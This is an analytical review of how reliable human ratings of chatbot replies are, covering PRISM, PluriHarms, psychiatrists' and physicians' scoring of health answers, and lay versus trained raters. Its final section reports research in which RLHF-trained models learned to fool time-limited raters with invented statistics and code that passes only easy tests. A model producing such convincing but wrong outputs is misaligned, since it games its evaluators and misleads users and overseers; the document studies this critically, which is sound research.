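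The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work on constructed preferences supports the second premise. People sometimes choose A over B but give B a higher number, much as some raters prefer one response in a comparison but score the other higher when rating each alone. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that such results arise because people hold mixed considerations and answer from whichever come to mind.

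The third premise needs its own evidence because rating differs from answering a policy survey. A rater reacts to a specific text, which may make it easier to form a view, but few people have thought about how a chatbot should discuss an insurrection.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and propose a way to detect each.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | How to detect it | What to do with it |
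|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Scores vary widely when the rater sees the same item again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misread item, a misused scale or an unclear criterion | Scores make no sense on clear-cut items, or groups interpret an item differently | Fix the task or screen the raters |
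| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Scores hold steady across these tests | Use it for training |

They also suggest reversing the order of two answers, and checking whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items about the same value.

The tests separate the types less neatly than the table implies. A constructed preference can also fail the repeat test, because someone who forms a view on the spot may form a different one next week. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated items alone can't distinguish a constructed preference from a non-attitude.

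### PRISM: scoring the same reply twice

PRISM, a collection of chatbot feedback, includes scores from 1 to 100 for individual replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of very similar items in it that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart, about 20% of all the similar pairs. In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical, yet the two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

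| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden topics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which they called a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that merely repeated the user's message received 47 and 1, and the researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading. The one genuine but unsettled preference involved scores of 63 and 85 for a chatbot reply that agreed with a user's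 statement about people who lead insurrections.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases into types by judging their content, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. The repeat test couldn't distinguish the types because all 44 cases had failed it. The researchers treat the close match between content and type as evidence for their scheme, but their method partly guarantees that match. For example, if the coders believe nobody can have a preference about a greeting, they will classify every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

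PRISM's raters could see several models' replies to one message, as in the question about South Africa's president, so a reply's score may depend on the replies shown with it. A plain "Hi there!" may look excellent beside a rude reply but mediocre beside a charming one.

The table gives little evidence that value-laden questions are especially affected. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and none of those was a non-attitude. Greetings and facts appear most often, probably because short stock exchanges are more likely to recur word for word. The analysis also leaves out every repeated item that raters scored consistently, so it can't show how common any of the types is.

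### PluriHarms: similar requests in different words

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed the other dataset, presented in *PluriHarms*, to study disagreement about harm. They had an AI model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and selected 150 of these versions, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels of harm. A hundred people in the United States then scored all 150 from 0 to 100. The instructions gave one example for each end of the scale, a question about Seattle's weather and one about trafficking children. Raters were to use their own values and judgment for everything in between.

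Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged three to be equivalent requests in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, version A | Average score, version B | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
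| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a constructed preference that depended on surface wording. They reject carelessness as an explanation because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters could tell clearly benign prompts from clearly harmful ones.

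The Goldman Sachs pair gives them some support. Both of its prompts ask for harmless public information, so the 5% of raters with large differences were probably careless or misused the scale. If carelessness were equally common elsewhere, it would explain only about a fifth of the large differences on the other two pairs. But slips may be harder to see at the bottom of the scale, where most scores are already close together.

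It is more doubtful that the prompts in each pair are equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output. The second could sound more like an engineering goal, which may be why its average score was 15 points lower. In the app pair, one version rules out exploiting any weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. For a different pair, the same researcher had decided that a stated safe purpose should make a prompt less harmful.

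For the remaining four pairs, the researcher decided which prompt was worse. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those scores are hard to explain by the person's values, but someone who briefly reversed the scale could easily have given them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of only 15 people, using two pairs of reworded prompts. Two participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

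### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

The results with the most serious implications for training both come from PluriHarms. They rely on an "inconsistency ratio" instead of the repeat or rewording tests. Three AI models assigned the prompts to harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

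inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

The researchers then split the raters at the median by consistency. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average, meaning they saw more harm. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent raters would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

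To estimate the effect on verdicts, they simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts when panels came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published percentage may combine the two, since they total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

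Some of these changes would occur whichever raters were left out. PluriHarms includes many borderline prompts by design, and a panel of five can easily reach a different verdict when scores are close to 50. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many changes to expect by chance.

A bigger problem is that good judgment can produce a high ratio. Suppose a theme has five prompts about money, ranging from how to avoid a scam to how to run one. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, which gives a variance of 17.5. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 1,000. If randomly chosen scores from each rater also have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are about 0.02 and 1. The second rater has distinguished mild requests from serious ones, yet their ratio is no better than random scoring would produce. Because Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from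 benign to harmful, attentive raters should often produce this kind of spread.

In this example, the rater with the lower ratio is also much stricter, averaging 94 compared with 50. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from how the ratio is calculated, so the gap is not good evidence that people with unstable views are more permissive.

### Weak preferences and different readings

A rater can give inconsistent answers to a repeated question and still have a preference. Suppose someone would choose answer A 70% of the time. Two of their judgments will match 58% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing. But about 70 of 100 such raters would choose A, which is a useful signal. Giving these raters less weight instead of excluding them would keep some of that signal.

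Telling this rater from someone who guesses would also take many repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 per rater. With 20, the estimated consistency has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point difference between the two raters.

Raters can each score consistently while measuring different things. One prompt that divided PluriHarms raters asked which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often. One rater might score the worst use somebody could make of the answer, while another scores the likely purpose of the question, and both could pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest interviewing raters. They also suggest comparing groups that are equally strict overall to find items the groups still score differently. This comparison can locate a difference but may not show whether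 it comes from what the groups think "harmful" means or from their values.

Filtering could also remove people who share an outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues found that gender, politics, education and other traits explained little of the variation in the ratio, so their filter would probably not exclude a particular demographic group, but it would exclude the more permissive raters. A chatbot trained on the remaining scores would probably refuse more requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a developer will accept to make the chatbot more useful. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

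The paper answers the objection that RLHF works well in practice by arguing that evaluations by human raters may share the same faults. It calculates that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250. It also defends its position on the burden of proof, since it claims only that some ratings are invalid, while standard practice assumes that all of them are valid. The evidence supports that modest claim and justifies adding repeated items to rating projects, but it does not justify discarding half the raters because of their inconsistency ratios.

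### Keeping the disagreement

Pluralists hold that when people disagree because they have different values, the training data should represent the disagreement instead of removing it. DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, follows this approach. *DICES Dataset* (2023) argues that earlier safety work neglected differences between populations, and describes using a large, demographically diverse set of raters. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the project treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias.

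*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can simulate people's answers, describes a part of DICES with 990 conversations. Its 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and each question received about 72 answers. With that many answers, an even split can be estimated to within about 12 percentage points, compared with 44 points for a panel of five. The two countries' raters would still have to differ by about 23 points on a single question for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

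In one of these conversations, a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters judged whether the reply was unsafe for any reason and could answer "unsure". If 36 people answered yes and 36 answered no, the split could come from two groups with firm, opposite views or from 72 people guessing. Asking them again would help distinguish these cases, since only about half of the guessers would repeat their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore present their tests as a step to take before pluralist methods, not as a replacement for them.

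PluriHarms provides evidence that many differences between raters are stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. It was off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when the examples showed the group's average scores instead. If individual differences were only noise, the person's own scores would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may reflect habits in using the scale, such as avoiding its extremes, rather than values.

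Demographic categories explain much less of this variation. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, and people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ones. But a model using demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when it included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. Even so, a panel with people from every group can still miss many of the views within each group.

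A developer who represents disagreement among raters must still decide what the chatbot should do. Adapting to each user works well for preferences about tone or length, where the user bears the consequences. Adapting is harder to defend when an answer could harm other people, because a user who asks how to defraud a relative would then decide whether the chatbot should help.

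## Clinicians scoring health answers

The raters in PluriHarms used their own values to judge harm and had little guidance. Clinicians who score health answers have professional training and often a detailed rubric. Jafari and colleagues gave three certified psychiatrists a rubric and a training session, but the psychiatrists' scores still agreed poorly.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem said plainly that hangovers were affecting his work, while another only hinted at his drinking by mentioning bad mornings and looks from his wife. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message.

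The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using a written description of every level. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written a reply.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Expert A's average | Expert B's average | Expert C's average |
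|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
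| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation (ICC) is below 0.40, the usual cutoff for "poor" reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to 0.223–0.556. To reach 0.80, a project would have to average scores from about 10 psychiatrists for active listening and about 42 for boundaries.

Alpha can fall below zero when raters differ in strictness, so the negative alpha on boundaries does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If three raters gave every reply a fixed score of 4, 3 and 2 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater scored any reply above another.

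### Disagreement by type of risk

The team also measured how far the three scores for a reply lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for replies to suicidal users, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of ten categories. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, but the distance for replies about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

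They suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal person. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Each category had only 36 replies, and the team reports no adjustment for comparing two categories near the ends of a list of ten, so the exact order of the categories is uncertain. But there is no sign that psychiatrists agree more when a life may be at stake.

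### Three clinical outlooks

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that could not. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasised culture and the circumstances a chatbot can't see, such as how isolated the user is. So they wanted replies to make explicit that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional.

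Jafari and colleagues argue that the three clinicians disagree because they hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. They conclude that more training would only make the clinicians conform, and that an average of their scores would represent nobody's view.

The evidence for this is strongest on boundaries, where Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert C's averages for correctness and relevance were close to Expert B's, and those for the two harm factors were the highest of the three experts, so Expert C was not a harsh marker in general. If the experts had differed only by the gaps between their averages, their scores on boundaries would have been about 0.69 points from their mean. The actual distance was about 0.77, so nearly all the disagreement on this factor was a steady difference in standards.

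The rubric's wording probably caused some of the disagreement, though. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while Level 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and suggests seeing a doctor partly matches both levels. Expert C would give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, while Expert A told the interviewers that suggesting professional help without claiming to be therapy was enough. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4.

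The two experts might well have agreed if the rubric had included separate questions on whether the reply disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it overstepped. They would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but the developer could then have made that decision openly instead of hiding it in an average. Expert C gave nearly every reply the same score, so the ranking by average depends almost entirely on Experts A and B.

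On other factors, the case for principled disagreement is weaker. On active listening, consistent differences between the psychiatrists would alone put scores only 0.14 points from their mean, but the actual distance was about 0.43, so most of the disagreement changed from reply to reply. The psychiatrists may have been applying their philosophies to the details of each case, or they may have been inconsistent. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so there is no way to separate these explanations using the study's data.

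The interviews can't separate them either. They took place after the rating, and the researchers used them to look for explanations of the disagreement. A person can sincerely explain a score they would not give again. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the researchers also can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. In a stronger test, researchers would ask several psychiatrists of each type to state their outlook in advance, then check whether those who share one give similar scores.

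The paper also appears to misread its harm scale. It treats high scores as meaning greater danger and concludes that Expert C saw the replies as both more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did. In the printed rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If Expert C followed the rubric, this psychiatrist considered the replies safer than the other two experts did, but found them lacking in warmth and disclaimers. Those ratings could still reflect a coherent outlook, though not the one the paper describes.

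### Similar replies and missing patients

The psychiatrists' average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so they saw little danger in most replies. The replies therefore had few real differences in harm for an ICC to detect. Scores for severity of harm lay about 0.48 points from their mean, not much farther than scores for active listening, but the ICC was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.295 for active listening. The low ICC is still the relevant figure for a developer choosing between replies this similar.

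The psychiatrists also knew almost nothing about the users. Expert B had to imagine who was receiving each reply and remarked, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Reassurance that comforts one user could delay treatment for another. Jafari and colleagues think a better rubric could not remove this limit of rating isolated replies. A description of the user could reduce the problem, because all three psychiatrists would then judge the reply for the same person. But the developer would learn less from the ratings about how the reply works for anyone else, and a chatbot often doesn't know who the user is.

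### Psychiatry's own record of agreement

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Before the American Psychiatric Association released its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, researchers tested the manual's reliability at 11 academic centres. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians independently interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that a computerised checklist prompted each clinician.

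In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, Florian Seemüller gives kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. The kappa for major depression was only 0.28, which critics of the DSM-5 field trials often cite, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

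These results make poor agreement about chatbot replies less surprising, but don't fully explain it. Of the five kappas, only the one for major depression is below Jafari and colleagues' highest ICC. Patients in the field trials could also describe their symptoms differently in a second interview, a source of disagreement that the chatbot study lacked. But the field trial clinicians could ask questions, and their patients probably differed from each other more than the chatbot replies did.

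Agreement also depends on how the interview is conducted. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression when interviewers used a standardised interview. The people interviewed were different, so the fixed procedure may not explain all of the improvement over 0.28. A fixed list of questions can miss things a free conversation would reveal, so the more reliable diagnoses weren't necessarily more accurate.

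### HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) breaks the judgment of a health answer into criteria that the answer either meets or doesn't. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin needles. An answer gains 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 if it invents clinical information. An AI model normally marks the answers, so OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to check the model's marking.

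Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Across seven topics, disagreement was highest on whether replies sought missing context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest on hedging, or how replies express uncertainty (19.2%).

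The physicians' overall agreement rate of 77.5% can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' results because it includes agreement by chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives an agreement of about 0.36. Part of that comes from some criteria being easier to meet than others, which accounts for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts. Without it, agreement about which replies meet a given criterion is roughly 0.25, within the range of the psychiatrists' ICCs.

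Yes-or-no criteria therefore did not clearly make clinicians better at telling replies apart. They may have reduced differences in strictness, since physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. To score a broad factor such as boundaries, a rater has to decide what it covers, how much weight to give each part, and how good a reply must be to earn a 4. A single yes-or-no criterion leaves fewer of these decisions to the rater.

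Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to noise in how physicians judged individual cases, but their model doesn't separate that noise from real differences between replies. The rate at which two physicians disagreed suggests that about 60% of the total variation is noise and 22% is real differences.

Their results on missing information support Expert B's explanation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that doctors themselves lack a clear answer. The comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria involved, and judging whether a reply asked for the right details may be harder than judging whether it gave a fact. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

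Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could easily have missed an effect of familiarity.

### Disagreement about the criteria themselves

These agreement figures cover only 34 general criteria, such as whether a reply seeks missing context. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) explains that a general criterion applied to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of clinicians considered it relevant. General criteria make up 14.1% of the criteria in the full test. A physician wrote each of the rest for a particular question, and the agreement figures don't show whether other physicians would have chosen the same criteria. A reply can also meet every criterion and still contain a mistake that none of them covers.

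In the 2026 study *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same AI outputs. The rankings from two clinicians' rubrics had a median correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the experiment. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics would put about 69% to 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order. Using a rubric can therefore move disagreement from the scoring to the choice of criteria, and measuring agreement on one fixed rubric won't detect it.

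How well raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models' answers were correct, with an average alpha of 0.598. When the same physicians rated how difficult the questions were, alpha was only 0.208. Their training cannot explain this gap, though some of it may come from a narrower spread of difficulty.

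Later versions of HealthBench changed both the cases and the criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own professional questions. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, and the score adjusts for reply length.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the test for Japan. An AI model drafted criteria, one physician selected and edited them, and two reviewers then checked each one. The reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to how rarely reviewers found a problem, and they treat the high agreement as confirmation of quality. However, both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria, so they agreed on a problem in only about 0.1%. In the other 6.3%, one reviewer saw a problem that the other didn't. A project might want to examine those criteria before calling them sound.

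### Clinically trained and lay raters on the same replies

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared lay and clinically trained raters of emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: without a special role, as a close friend, and as a therapist.

The raters marked whether each of nine behaviours was present and, if so, how strong it was. The researchers grouped the behaviours into soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame). Two people from a university counselling programme judged 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults judged the same 60 and 30 others, with about three people per reply.

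| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average compared with trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviours present that the lay majority detected | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours absent that the lay majority marked absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

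The last two rows count only behaviours on which both trained raters gave the same answer.

The trained raters agreed far more closely on soothing (0.80) than the psychiatrists did on empathy (0.204). The trained raters were looking for specific behaviours and came from the same counselling programme, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a varied set of replies. Any of these could have raised agreement, but the result suggests that poor agreement about emotional replies isn't inevitable among people with clinical training.

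Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people have a blind spot for endorsement, because a majority of lay raters detected only 18 of 30 instances. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so the true rate could be as high as the rate for reframing. Lay raters were also more reluctant to mark endorsement as present, which reduced both detections and false alarms. The two percentages in the last rows add up to between 145 and 147 for all three groups of behaviours, so lay majorities distinguished present from absent behaviours about equally well in each group.

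Much of the lay raters' error on endorsement may be random, since their average agreed with the trained average about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. More lay raters per reply would probably make the strength ratings more accurate, but a developer who relied on majority votes would still miss many instances unless it lowered the threshold.

Lay raters also scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, averaging 2.87 for the friend's replies, 2.78 for the therapist's and 2.73 for replies without a role. The friend endorsed users' views more than the therapist did, and Chi and colleagues reasonably warn that helpfulness ratings can hide this difference. But the trained raters did not score helpfulness, so the study doesn't show that they would have preferred the therapist's replies. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when somebody has treated the user unfairly. The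 lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems, and the people who wrote the posts might have rated the replies differently.

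## Judging code and long passages under time limits

Researchers can check raters' verdicts on code and long passages against gold labels, because a program can be tested and a question about a story usually has one best answer. The psychiatrists' task had no answer key, so nobody could count their mistakes. The hard part for raters here is finding the answer in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a few minutes per item and tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder to catch.

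Their main measure is the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had set the gold labels. The programming problems came from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

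The team trained two small models, one for each task. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so to imitate raters, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

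The raters for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The raters for the coding task were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All the raters had passed a practice round that removed careless workers and people who simply agreed with the model. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

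| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The paper reports that false approvals rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points, from the first and third rows. The relative increases are 59% and 62%.

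The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If each output received one verdict, the 18-point rise on APPS has a margin of error of about 13 points. But nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the rise wasn't due to only a few raters.

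### How the answers changed

Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent a quotation unrelated to its choice. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about economic benefits, and the rater agreed, citing the statistics as the reason.

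In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater tried, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One of the trained model's programs passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of following the program.

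A model can learn to write wrong programs that look right without intending to deceive. Suppose it writes 100 programs, of which 20 work, 20 pass the easy tests but fail harder ones, and 60 fail the easy tests. A reward based on easy tests treats the first two groups alike. If the model can't learn to solve more problems but can learn to handle simple inputs, training might turn 30 of the obvious failures into programs that pass the easy tests. There would still be 20 working programs, but the share of wrong programs that look right would rise from 25% to 63%. A reward model trained on the verdicts of raters who stop at easy tests would create the same incentive.

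As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels instead. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals increased much less.

### Accuracy, false approvals and agreement

A rater's overall accuracy can stay the same while false approvals rise. Suppose half of 100 outputs are correct, both before and after training:

| | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Overall approval | Accuracy | False-approval rate |
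|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| After training | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The rater accepts ten more correct outputs and ten more wrong ones, so the rater's accuracy stays the same. A developer who tracks approval sees a 20-point improvement in a model that is still wrong half the time. Rater accuracy is even less informative when most outputs are correct. If 90 of 100 are correct, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate and catches no mistakes.

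Agreement between raters could rise too. If raters in this example made independent errors before training, two of them would agree on 58% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.16. Suppose that after training they all run the same easy tests and reach the same verdicts, except that each rater reverses a random 5%. Two raters would then agree on about 90% of outputs, with a kappa of about 0.78, but they would still accept half of the wrong ones, and so would a majority vote.

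The programming raters appear to share mistakes. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, while a rater's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with the gold label. If correctness were the only thing connecting their verdicts, the correlation between two raters would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so something else must also have influenced both raters. One likely influence is whether the code passed easy tests, since passing the two easiest correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts.

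### Objections to the experiment

Raters had three minutes for passages of about 3,800 words, which would each take most adults around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to skim. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The QuALITY results therefore come from people who mostly could not check an answer. Wen and colleagues respond that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who take about a minute to give it. They didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so it's unclear how much more time or more skilled raters would reduce the effect.

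The payments may also have encouraged overconfidence. A programming rater earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for answering "unsure". A rater who guessed at random and claimed to be certain would therefore earn $5 on average. The same payments applied to both models' programs, so they don't readily explain the increase in false approvals. But the raters' stated confidence is hard to interpret, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

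The reading experiment has a more damaging problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected its code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model in training received only a version cut to 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no story to check its answers against.

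Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training result, in which reward rose while accuracy slightly fell. Their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or the prompts as well as the missing text.

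Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real raters under time pressure can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but a developer has no reason to hide the story from the model that must answer questions about it. The paper also presented its method as standard practice.

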